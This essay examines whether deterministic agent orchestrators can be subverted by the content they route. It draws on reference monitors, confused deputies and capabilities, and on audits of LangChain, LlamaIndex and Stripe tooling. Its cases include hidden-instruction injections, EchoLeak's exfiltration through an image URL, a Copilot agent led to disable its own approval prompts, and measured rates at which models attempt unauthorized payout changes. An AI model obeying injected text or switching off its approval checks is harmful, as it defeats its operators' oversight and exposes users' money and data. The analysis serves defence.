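# Can a deterministic orchestrator be subverted by the content it routes?

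## What a deterministic orchestrator is, and what would count as subverting it

### Agents, tools and the code around the model

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, takes actions through other software. The model itself only produces text, so to look up an order or send an email, it produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives values for its arguments. Ordinary code reads the tool call, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

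That ordinary code is the orchestrator. It passes content between one or more models and their tools, parses the replies and selects the next step. The security company Quarkslab describes a simple chain in which a user writes to an application, which manages the session and forwards the message to a model. The model may request a tool, and the tool reaches a backend such as a database. The application is the orchestrator in this chain. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) lists looping, branching, sequencing, binding variables and handling errors as the kinds of step that suit such code.

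"Orchestrator" can also mean a language model that assigns tasks to other agents, as in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), where injected text can lead it to send a task to an unsuitable agent. A deterministic orchestrator contains no model. Given the same input and stored state, it produces the same output every time.

An invented example is the support desk of an online shop. When a customer writes a ticket, the orchestrator sends it with a fixed instruction to a model. The model answers in JSON, a text format made of named fields, using the fields `route`, `amount` and `message`. The orchestrator's code reads `route` and takes one of three branches. On "refund", it pays the amount back to the customer's card, up to a £100 limit set in the shop's settings file. On "reply", it emails the message to the customer. On "escalate", it shows the message on a screen for a member of staff.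 The whole program might be forty lines long, and none of its code interprets natural language.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in content a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool's reply. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

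David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 to warn against the familiar comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker puts database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which have slots that the database reads only as data. A language model has no such slots. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, likewise treats the problem as architectural and not fixable by rewording the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

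Newer models resist attacks better, but some attacks still succeed. In *FrontierBreach*, a late 2026 benchmark of office tasks by the security vendor PromptArmor, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of tests on Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% on GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2 and 34.9% across the original 21 models. Even a 2.4% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep sending tickets.

### Two positions on where the weakness lies

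If a model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, one response is to leave security decisions to ordinary code, which can't be persuaded. David C recommends that designers rely more on deterministic safeguards, with no language model in them, that limit what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model.

O'Reilly's essay *Beyond Prompt Injection* makes the case at greatest length. Detecting a disguised instruction is an open-ended task because an attacker can phrase it in any way, whereas checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. In the essay's hypothetical example, a purchasing agent's rules cap invoices at $50,000. Even if an attacker fools the model into proposing to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the proposal fails the check and no payment is made. The essay argues that the check must be code, because a second model acting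 as judge would have the same weakness as the first. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale says an attacker can confuse the model but not the stored state of the session. Kale similarly argues for splitting dangerous actions into a draft and a separate commit step that checks that state.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes research from 2024 to 2026 as converging on a deterministic policy outside the model that mediates the agent's actions. Several of the systems it names are based on the reference monitor, an old idea for a small, tamper-proof mechanism that checks every access to a protected resource.

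RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, states the opposing position most plainly: "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." RK points to tools with far broader permissions than the task needs, output that passes between components without a fresh check, and actions that run without an approval step. A better model fixes none of these problems. RK provides no measurements, but security researchers have reported cases that fit the diagnosis. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, covers a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities. Fogel said that in some attacks, allowlists (fixed lists of permitted values) made the attacker's work easier because the commands the attack needed were already on the list,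 and that in others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

Quarkslab demonstrated the same problem with a toy medical assistant that had a tool for fetching a patient's history by patient number. A logged-in patient who gave someone else's number got that person's record. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the current patient. This blocked the direct request, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded web page still worked. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024. A current model might well have refused, but the fault would have remained because the tool's code never compared the requested number with the logged-in patient's identity. Once Quarkslab added that comparison, the injection failed even with the original, weaker prompt.

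The fault was in ordinary code, as RK would predict, and the fix was more ordinary code, as David C would recommend. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, because David C's claim is about code that somebody could write, while RK's is about code that people have written.

Disagreement remains over cases in which the code is correct and harm follows anyway. The O'Reilly essay concedes that its checks work only on actions that arrive as typed tool calls, and that a few judgements, such as whether an email is phishing, have no schema to check against. For those, it relies on human review and reversible actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that it is hard to say in advance what an agent's security policy should be. A policy normally comes from a developer or from analysis of a known program, but an agent has a user with a loosely worded task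 and a model that in effect composes a new program each time. The support desk has a similar problem even though its program is fixed, because its code can look up the order, the price and the customer's card but not whether the kettle arrived broken.

### Why determinism is not immunity

We can write the orchestrator as a function *f*(*t*, *u*), where *t* is the trusted input and *u* is the untrusted content. The trusted input includes the routing rules, the refund limit and the shop's own records. The untrusted content is everything an outsider can write or influence. For the support desk, this includes both the ticket and the model's JSON answer, because the model generates the answer from the ticket.

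Determinism means that *f* has exactly one value for each pair (*t*, *u*). Run the desk on Monday and again on Friday with the same pair, and the same thing happens. This tells us nothing about what happens when *u* changes. For the content to have no effect, a different condition must hold:

*f*(*t*, *u*) = *f*(*t*, *u*′) for every *t*, *u* and *u*′.

This property is called noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for secrecy, where it requires that the actions of a user with clearance must not affect what a user without clearance sees. Applied to integrity, it requires that what an outsider writes must not affect what the trusted system does.

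Neither determinism nor noninterference implies the other. A router that picks a branch at random, without reading the ticket, is not deterministic, yet no ticket can influence it. The support desk is deterministic, but the content of a ticket determines its branch. One pair of inputs is enough to show that the desk violates noninterference, such as an answer *u* that routes to "refund" and an answer *u*′ that routes to "reply". The designers intended such a pair to exist. A desk that satisfied noninterference would treat every ticket from a given customer the same way, whatever the ticket said, and wouldn't need the model.

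The point holds for agents generally. Dongol (2026) observes in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* that a useful agent "violates this by design" because it pays the amount stated on an invoice, which an attacker may have written. The secrecy version is also too strict. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) describes an assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free hours. The reply a stranger receives depends on a private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by doing its job. In both papers, Dongol proposes a weaker condition that compares the agent with one whose model never obeys untrusted text.

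Determinism even has a use for an attacker, namely repeatability. An answer that produced a refund once will produce it again while the stored state stays the same. (The shop's testers get the same benefit.)

Good code can guarantee a limit on the range of *f*. Suppose the desk rejects any route other than its three words and any refund above £100. Then for every *u*, the result is a refund of at most £100, an email to the customer or a note to staff. An outsider may be able to choose among these results but cannot add to them. The designers can check beforehand whether they could tolerate each result, which they could never do for every possible ticket. I think this is the sound part of the first position. However, the guarantee is weaker when the fields allow more values. With refunds in whole pounds, `route` and `amount` allow 102 different results, but `message` is free text, and the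 number of possible messages has no useful bound.

### Four outcomes

Whether somebody has subverted the support desk depends on what has happened to it, and at least four different things could have.

Outcome (a) is a change to the orchestrator's own code or settings, which almost everyone would accept as subversion. Suppose the desk saves a summary of each ticket to a file, and the model's answer supplies the file's name. An answer that named the settings file could overwrite the £100 limit. Every later ticket, honest or not, would then pass through a different function from *f*. Dongol cites a real case, CVE-2025-53773, in which a comment in a source file led the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Fogel's redrawn sandboxes are another example.

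In outcome (b), the code and settings stay the same, but the orchestrator performs an action that its designers never planned for the task. Suppose the desk runs whichever internal function matches the name in `route`, instead of comparing `route` with three permitted words. If an answer named the function for closing accounts, the desk would close an account. The designers had made more actions available than they realised, and a fixed list of three routes would have excluded the extra ones. An action can also be unplanned for the task at hand even if it was built for another. In a scenario of Kale's, a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the document leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Both functions exist for good reasons and every call passes validation, but nobody asked for either action.

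Outcome (c) is a harder case because the orchestrator performs a planned kind of action, but an outsider has chosen the branch or a value. For example, a ticket might get the model to answer "refund" for a customer the shop owes nothing, or to enter £90 instead of £20. The code finds a valid route and an amount below the limit, so it pays. Branch steering is when false data makes a fixed plan take a branch that doesn't fit the true situation. It doesn't require an injected instruction, since a customer can cause it by lying about the kettle. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out the user's intended steps in the intended order and still transfer money to a bank account chosen by an attacker. *Agentic AIs OODA Loop Problem* (2025) says that AI systems can process their input accurately and still produce a "fully corrupt" result, which is equally true of a simple deterministic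 orchestrator.

Dongol's invoice example shows why people might disagree about whether that is subversion. An agent is asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. One doctored invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, another to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, and another to delete Bob's email afterwards. An agent that never obeyed such text would still pay whichever payee the invoice named, so the first instruction gains Mallory no more than an ordinary forged invoice would. Dongol's criterion therefore accepts the changed payee, which is outcome (c), and rejects the extra payment and the deletion, which are outcome (b). This seems right as a measure of what injection adds, but the money still goes to Mallory, and Dongol says explicitly that this kind of weakness has to be fixed in the plan itself.

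Sometimes the repair is easy. The patient number in Quarkslab's demonstration was a value of this kind, and one version of the fix takes it from the login session instead of the model's answer. This moves the value from *u* to *t*, so nothing in an uploaded document can change whose record is returned. The shop can't make the same repair for the kettle because it has no trusted record of the kettle's condition.

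Outcome (c) is probably also more common than the headline figures for injection suggest. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a standard test suite for agents, to compare fixed injected goals with goals close to the user's real task. With a single attempt, fixed goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.8% of cases, while nearby goals that made the result incorrect succeeded in 13.7%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.7% and 3.4%. Harmful nearby goals succeeded less often, in 2.1% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4% for Claude Opus 5.

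Finally, in outcome (d) the orchestrator passes harmful content unchanged to a component that acts on it. For example, the desk escalates a ticket, and the staff screen displays the message as a web page and fetches an image from whatever address the message contains. In EchoLeak, another published attack that Dongol examines, an email led Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data in the address of an image in its answer. When the user's client fetched the image, the request carried the data out. The receiving component may also be a second model. RK describes a pipeline in which one model summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary to an agent that can write to a production system, so a stranger gains influence over that system that nobody granted. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because someone with less authority leads it to misuse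 its own.

In outcome (d), the orchestrator moved a string exactly as its specification required, so one could object that nobody subverted it. But the orchestrator is often the last component with a record of where the string came from. If the message reaches the staff screen without any mark of its origin, the screen's code cannot distinguish a stranger's text from the shop's own.

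## The classical argument: reference monitors and confused deputies

Computer security researchers had to deal with programs that act for strangers decades before language models were connected to payment systems. The design that agent builders now copy, the reference monitor, comes from a report James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a failure, the confused deputy, that even a perfect reference monitor would have allowed.

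### A guard for shared computers

In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had protected classified work by running one job at a time or by clearing every user for the most secret file on the machine, and neither method allowed this kind of sharing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called the resulting threat the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. Manufacturers had built in protection against accidents, such as a faulty program accessing another program's memory, but almost none against deliberate attack.

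Anderson proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the user has permission for that kind of use. One can picture the permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that does the checking has to be tamperproof, run on every access and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

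Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program had to call the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not run on every access. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because nobody could fully analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it several times, which Anderson thought was enough to show that it could not protect itself.

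In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a set of design principles, two of which matter most here. Complete mediation extends Anderson's requirement that the check always run. The system must check every access to every object and update any remembered answer when permissions change. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the rights the job needs, so that a mistake does less damage. Narisetty and colleagues apply these principles to agents and describe every credible action-level defence as a reference monitor between the agent and its tools.

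Anderson thought that a system offering only fixed queries was much easier to secure than one on which users could write programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson warned that even a fixed-query system might contain a trap door, left by a dishonest developer, that a particular input string would open. Prompt injection can have a similar effect without a dishonest developer. Customers of the support desk write tickets, not programs, but where a model turns tickets into tool calls, anyone who can write a ticket has some of the power that Anderson associated with programming.

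### What the requirements demand of an orchestrator

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies Anderson's criteria to AI agents, notes that the criteria test a mechanism, not a whole system. So the designers have to decide which part of the orchestrator is the monitor. In the support desk, the monitor is the few lines of code that compare `route` with three permitted words and `amount` with the £100 limit.

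For those lines to be tamperproof, nothing an outsider writes may change them or the settings they read. A desk that lets the model's answer choose a file name can fail this requirement. The obvious precaution is to keep the rules where neither the model nor its tools can write. A second model acting as judge is harder to protect. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that such a judge is outside the agent but still exposed to the data, because it reads the text of the action it judges. A comparison with £100 also takes the attacker's number as input, but no number can change how the comparison works.

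Running a reference monitor on every access is hard because an orchestrator can affect the world without a tool call. In EchoLeak, data leaked out through an image URL, which a monitor that inspected only tool calls would have missed. Narisetty and colleagues class such side channels as failures of complete mediation. *Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor on the host computer, at the layer where data enters and leaves, and runs it on every incoming and outgoing event.

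Anderson also required that if the check doesn't apply to some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to analyse. An orchestrator that skips the check for a "trusted" email tool, or a framework that leaves checking off by default, therefore enlarges the monitor to include everything it doesn't check.

The desk's own forty lines are small enough to analyse, but they depend on a JSON parser, a language runtime and an operating system, and a fault in any of these could defeat the check. A policy can also be unverifiable even when the code that enforces it is simple. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a policy written by a language model, where simple code correctly enforces rules that perhaps nobody has examined.

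Testing alone cannot meet this requirement either. Other organizations at the time hired "tiger teams" to break into their systems, and Anderson observed that no known team had yet failed to break in. He argued that even if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown.

### What a proof can settle

The alternative to testing is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input it covers. *Ring-0 by Default* cites seL4, an operating system kernel, as evidence that this can be done for a real system. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, more work than any shop would put into a support desk.

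Formal verification has since become easier. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first patching bugs it had found. The proofs cover security properties of the libraries' code. For a library for RISC-V chips, for example, they show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

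The desk's JSON parser needs this kind of assurance, which also makes Anderson's third requirement seem much easier to meet. But none of these proofs addresses whether an access policy is correct, so a program free of memory errors can still authorize every employee to withdraw all the company's money.

A proof could also show that the desk never refunds more than £100, but not that £100 is the right limit or that this customer's kettle arrived broken. Anderson left such questions to "an external authority", which made sense for an organisation that already had rules about who could read a secret file. The shop has to invent its own rules, and they depend partly on facts that only the customer knows.

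Anderson's requirements also do not establish on whose behalf a request is made. The monitor was supposed to limit each program to what the authority had permitted "for the user on whose behalf the program is executed". This wording assumes that there is one such user and the system knows who it is. When listing what the principles do not cover, Anderson acknowledges that they depend on positive identification of all users at all times. Hardy describes a program that acted for two parties at once.

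### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes events that took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare had a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file named in the compiler's code. To let it write there, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

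The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

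The access check correctly let the compiler open the file, because the compiler's licence allowed it to write in SYSX. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler's licence was sufficient, so the check didn't depend on the user's rights. None of this requires a flaw in the operating system's checking code. A monitor that met all three of Anderson's requirements would also have opened the file if its table gave the compiler the same licence.

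Hardy considers the obvious repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in SYSX either, because a user with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A rule against (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong only when somebody else added the licence.

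The compiler was an ordinary deterministic program that did no reasoning, and the same command would have destroyed the billing file every time. Hardy's case is therefore enough to refute the claim that only a component that reasons can be a confused deputy. Defenders of deterministic safeguards are right that nobody can persuade such code, but the user at Tymshare only had to supply a file name in a field that accepted file names.

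Least privilege would have saved the billing file, because the compiler could have written only to (SYSX)STAT in that directory. But the user could then have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. Alan Karp makes the general point in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller began in 2026: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp adds that least privilege has nothing to do with the problem. That seems too strong, because least privilege would have limited which files the user could destroy, though it would not have removed the confusion.

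### Ambient authority and capabilities

According to Hardy, the failure occurred because the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a name. The operating system then applied whatever authority the compiler had.

Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions apply to all its requests without the program choosing which to use. Miller (2009), in a discussion of web standards, sets out two conditions for avoiding it. A request should use only permissions the requester has, and only those the requester has chosen to include. Tymshare's system met only the first condition.

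Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then request the output file on the user's authority, and the request for (SYSX)BILL would properly fail. The staff soon found programs that needed more than two authorities, and kinds of authority unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file had already become complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

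Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it would never handle a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Neither the compiler nor the operating system would have to work out whose authority applied, because each write would use the authority carried by the capability itself.

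The same change would also work for Quarkslab's medical assistant, whose history tool took a patient number from the model and used its own access to look up the record. With capabilities, the login session would give the tool a reference to the current patient's record. An instruction in an uploaded page could still name another patient, but the tool would have no reference to that patient's record. The comparison Quarkslab added protects that one tool equally well, but a programmer has to remember to write one for every other tool that needs it.

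A language model can't hold a capability in the strict sense, because it emits text and anyone can copy text. The orchestrator would have to keep the real references and let the model choose among labels for them. An attacker who influences the model could still steer that choice, but only among references already supplied for the task.

Hardy reports that systems built entirely on capabilities were usually smaller than their equivalents, while systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS, so the comparison wasn't neutral. The warning about mixtures still matters for agents because most of the mailboxes, databases and payment services they use control access by account and password or key.

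### Requests that pass through three parties

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009) extends Hardy's argument from one operating system to the web. An access control list (ACL) records who may use a resource and how. Close argues that ACLs cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties take part, because the system loses necessary information as a message passes from one party to the next. He attributes two common attacks on websites to this flaw, including cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

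A message by Close (2009) gives the example of a photo site and a printing site that keep files with the same storage service. To print a picture, the photo site asks the printing site where to send it, receives the address of a new file, and asks the storage service to copy the picture there. But the printing site could instead reply with the address of another of the user's photos. The photo site would pass this address on, and the storage service would overwrite that photo because the photo site has permission to write to it, even though the printing site does not.

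Much the same thing could happen to an agent orchestrator. One tool returns a file identifier, and the orchestrator puts it in a call to another tool. The only credential that tool receives is the orchestrator's key. This can happen even if the orchestrator is deterministic and no language model misreads anything. Close concludes that a site cannot safely include a third party's identifier in its own request if access depends on who sent the request.

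The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected *ACLs don't*, and Close linked to the rejection from the paper's page. The most substantial public reply came in an argument about CORS, a standard that lets a web page from one site make requests to another. Close argued that CORS was vulnerable because it relied on ambient authority. Hickson (2010) replied that ambient authority is no more a vulnerability than HTML's use of markup, because both can be misused and the fault then lies in the software that misuses them. Hickson told developers not to act on behalf of other sites, and not to include their data in a request without verifying it.

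Close (2010) predicted that developers would find such a rule, known as "Don't Be A Deputy", onerous and easy to get wrong. Close also said that some programs, such as a general-purpose client for the publishing protocol AtomPub, couldn't follow it at all. Hickson replied that AtomPub wasn't designed for use with CORS. Hill (2011), who co-chaired the working group that later took over the standard, thought the debate had conflated several issues and that the design at the time had dealt with many of them.

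Hickson is right that programs can be correct under ambient authority. Quarkslab's repaired tool is an example, but it had a trusted value, the identity of the logged-in patient, to compare with the untrusted one. The rule is much less useful where no trusted value exists, and an agent that reads other people's messages and acts on them can hardly avoid being a deputy.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces the same loss of information through a multi-agent system. A user permits an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without specifying that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent's tool presents a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The final service can identify its caller, but it receives nothing to show that a stranger's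 email caused the call or that the user had authorised only a summary. If the orchestrator and finance agent had passed on the restriction, the service could have refused the payment.

### Paying an invoice

Passing on the user's restrictions wouldn't help if the user had asked for the payment. In Dongol's example, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, but Mallory has altered the account number on it. A capability to pay from the user's account identifies that account and grants the right to spend from it, but does not specify the payee. The user supplied the capability deliberately, and the agent used it for the right task. Mallory needed no permission because she supplied only an account number.

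We cannot tell an honest case from a fraudulent one just by checking whether the deputy used authority that the requester lacks. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy formally. A user *U* lacks some right over a resource, a deputy *D* has it, and *D* exercises it because of a request from *U*. This definition fits Hardy's compiler exactly, but it also fits the support desk whenever it pays a refund that it owes. The desk's job is to move money out of the shop's account in response to tickets from customers, who have no right to move it themselves.

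A stricter definition comes from Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They model programs in a small formal language and consider each resource that an attacker would like to change. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each such resource, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The resource ends with the same contents whatever the attacker does.
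- The attacker could have written those contents directly, without the deputy.

The first condition is noninterference for a single resource. The second covers cases where the attacker gained nothing by going through the deputy.

Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, in which the attacker names the resource. They then give counterexamples in which the deputy already holds the capability. In one, which has the same structure as the altered invoice, a trusted program copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location. In another, a minimal case of branch steering, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value, which determines whether the program writes 41 or 42.

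They also prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if trusted code never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to change. For the invoice agent, this would mean having no right to pay. They concede that the restrictions make their language "useless for almost all practical purposes".

Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks writes of values labeled untrusted to protected resources. When the labels also record influence through branches, this method prevents every confused deputy attack in the model. But it would also block honest payments in the invoice example, because Bob's account number arrived by email too.

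The model does allow a programmer to endorse a step by declaring that outside influence is intended there. Rajani and colleagues need this for Hardy's compiler too, since a user legitimately affects the billing file by submitting a longer program. But their guarantee does not cover endorsed steps. The programmer of an invoice agent would have to endorse the payment, the step Mallory wants to influence, so the payment's safety would depend on whatever checks the programmer had added.

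One such check is to restrict the destination. The capabilities in *DelegateGuard* (2026) specify who may use them, for what purpose and with which destinations. A capability limited to the account that Bob registered last year would exclude Mallory's. This is a good solution for regular suppliers, although most of the protection comes from the list of destinations, which an ordinary allowlist could enforce as well. Jerry Leichter complained that advocates of capabilities tend to meet an objection by extending the model, and Frantz (2015) replied to him in *Capability Myths Demolished*. The complaint has some force here, since Hardy's original capability would not have protected the owner.

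A new supplier has no registered account. More generally, according to *Kairos*, whether an action is authorised often depends on provenance that a monitor can only approximate and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* instead holds the action and decides later, before it takes effect. For the invoice, the delay would give the owner time to ring the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

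## Source code audits: what agent frameworks check before they act

Many developers build their orchestrator on a framework, a library that supplies the loop around the model. The resulting agent has the checks that the framework performs by default, plus any that the developer adds. The source code of several frameworks is public, so anyone can look for a reference monitor in it.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for deterministic code that checks the actual argument values against a policy after the model produces a tool call, and refuses the call if the check fails or breaks. In June 2026, there was no such code by default in LangChain and its companion LangGraph, in LlamaIndex, or in the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

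### From the model's reply to the tool

The path from reply to action is short. In LangChain, it has four steps:

1. The model names a tool and gives values for its arguments.
2. The framework looks up the name in a table of tools that the developer has registered.
3. In most cases, shared code checks the shape of the arguments, for example that an amount is a number.
4. The framework runs the tool with the model's values.

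An authorization check belongs between the third and fourth steps, when the code has the final values but hasn't acted on them. LangChain lets developers attach callback functions to this process, but these are for observing it, and developers can't rely on a callback's return value to stop the call.

LlamaIndex similarly checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model without raising a security alert. The Stripe toolkit has two coarse limits: a fixed list of permitted actions and the permissions of the merchant's API key (the credential that software uses to access the account). Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values as the model wrote them.

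### Well-formed and authorized values

All three therefore have tool gating, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. The developer decides which tools the agent may call. They lack per-call authorization, a check on whether to allow a particular call with its argument values.

The audit's main example is an agent with a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's payouts. The merchant's account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, but text planted by an attacker leads the model to propose `acct_ATTACKER_999`. Tool gating doesn't block the change, because the developer gave the agent this tool. The type schema, which states what kind of value each argument takes, doesn't block it either, because both values are strings that look like account identifiers.

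A stricter schema of the same kind would also fail. A test of form, *S*(*v*), depends only on the value *v*, so it gives the same answer for any two values of the same form. The two accounts differ in who owns them, which isn't in the string. An authorization test, *A*(*v*, *c*), also needs trusted context *c*, such as a record of the merchant's accounts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a policy checker for agents, lists more things the answer may depend on, including earlier actions, what the user has seen and whether the agent has already attempted the operation.

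A schema that permits only the merchant's account would reject the attacker's. But such a schema contains an allowlist, and someone has to know the right account beforehand to write it.

### How often models attempt such calls

The missing check matters because models sometimes propose unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models, in which the injected text presented the dangerous action as a step needed to finish the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The test ran in a sandbox with no route to a real service, so none of the attempts was a breach.

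The rates behind these means varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the unauthorized call every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The wording of the injection also mattered. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the call in 2.7% of trials when the injection was crude and 45.9% when it appeared to be part of the task. A developer who tests an agent only with crude injections could therefore wrongly conclude that it needs no further check.

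All the scenarios came from one author and lasted a single turn, so the exact rates may not hold for other agents. But even a low rate would justify a check.

### ScopeGate's checks

Mellafe Zuvic also built the missing component, ScopeGate. It receives the proposed tool, its arguments and some trusted context, and applies four tests in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value on its allowlist.
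3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For tools that need one, the trusted context must contain an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice.

ScopeGate allows a call that passes every test. It refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in ScopeGate itself.

In the demonstration, fixed text containing the attacker's payout account stood in for the model's reply. LangChain's normal dispatch code changed the account on a mock payment system. When the same call went through ScopeGate, the second test rejected it and the tool never ran. A similar demonstration showed the gap in LlamaIndex.

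Mellafe Zuvic then tried to get unauthorized calls past ScopeGate. The first test used a fixed set of 48 calls, including altered spellings, look-alike characters, wrong data types and odd amounts, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. In the second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed. ScopeGate wrongly denied none of the 10 benign cases.

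The zeros are less informative than they look. If the allowlist contains one account and the code compares strings exactly, no other string can pass, so the attacks mostly tested whether the code worked as intended. The benign sample is also small. If ScopeGate wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten, ten trials would still show no false denials about a third of the time.

### The amount that was not a number

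An earlier prototype did let through one of the 48 calls, in which the amount was NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The prototype used a simple comparison to catch amounts that were too large, but under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A rule such as "refuse if the amount exceeds 100" therefore doesn't refuse NaN. The repaired version uses a rule of the form "allow only if the amount is between 0 and 100", which does refuse NaN, and also requires the number to be finite.

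The two rules are equivalent only for ordinary numbers. The prototype was deterministic, but its rule was wrong. This is a small example of why Anderson wanted a monitor simple enough to analyse completely. It is also a reason to prefer checks that define what is permitted, since checks that define what is forbidden let through whatever their author didn't think of.

### Calls that pass every test

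Even correct code is still vulnerable to the branch steering and false values described earlier. The ceiling in the published algorithm also applies to each call separately, so several small refunds with different idempotency keys could together exceed it. A shop would need a running total to prevent this. The allowlist also means that a merchant who really does change banks has to wait for somebody to update it.

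Kale proposes in SC Media checking the user's request instead. The orchestrator, not the model, would sign a digest of the original request together with the operation it calls for, and each tool would refuse any other operation. This would stop a payout change that nobody requested. As Kale describes it, the digest would not catch a wrong account number in a change the merchant did request.

### Keeping the policy away from the model

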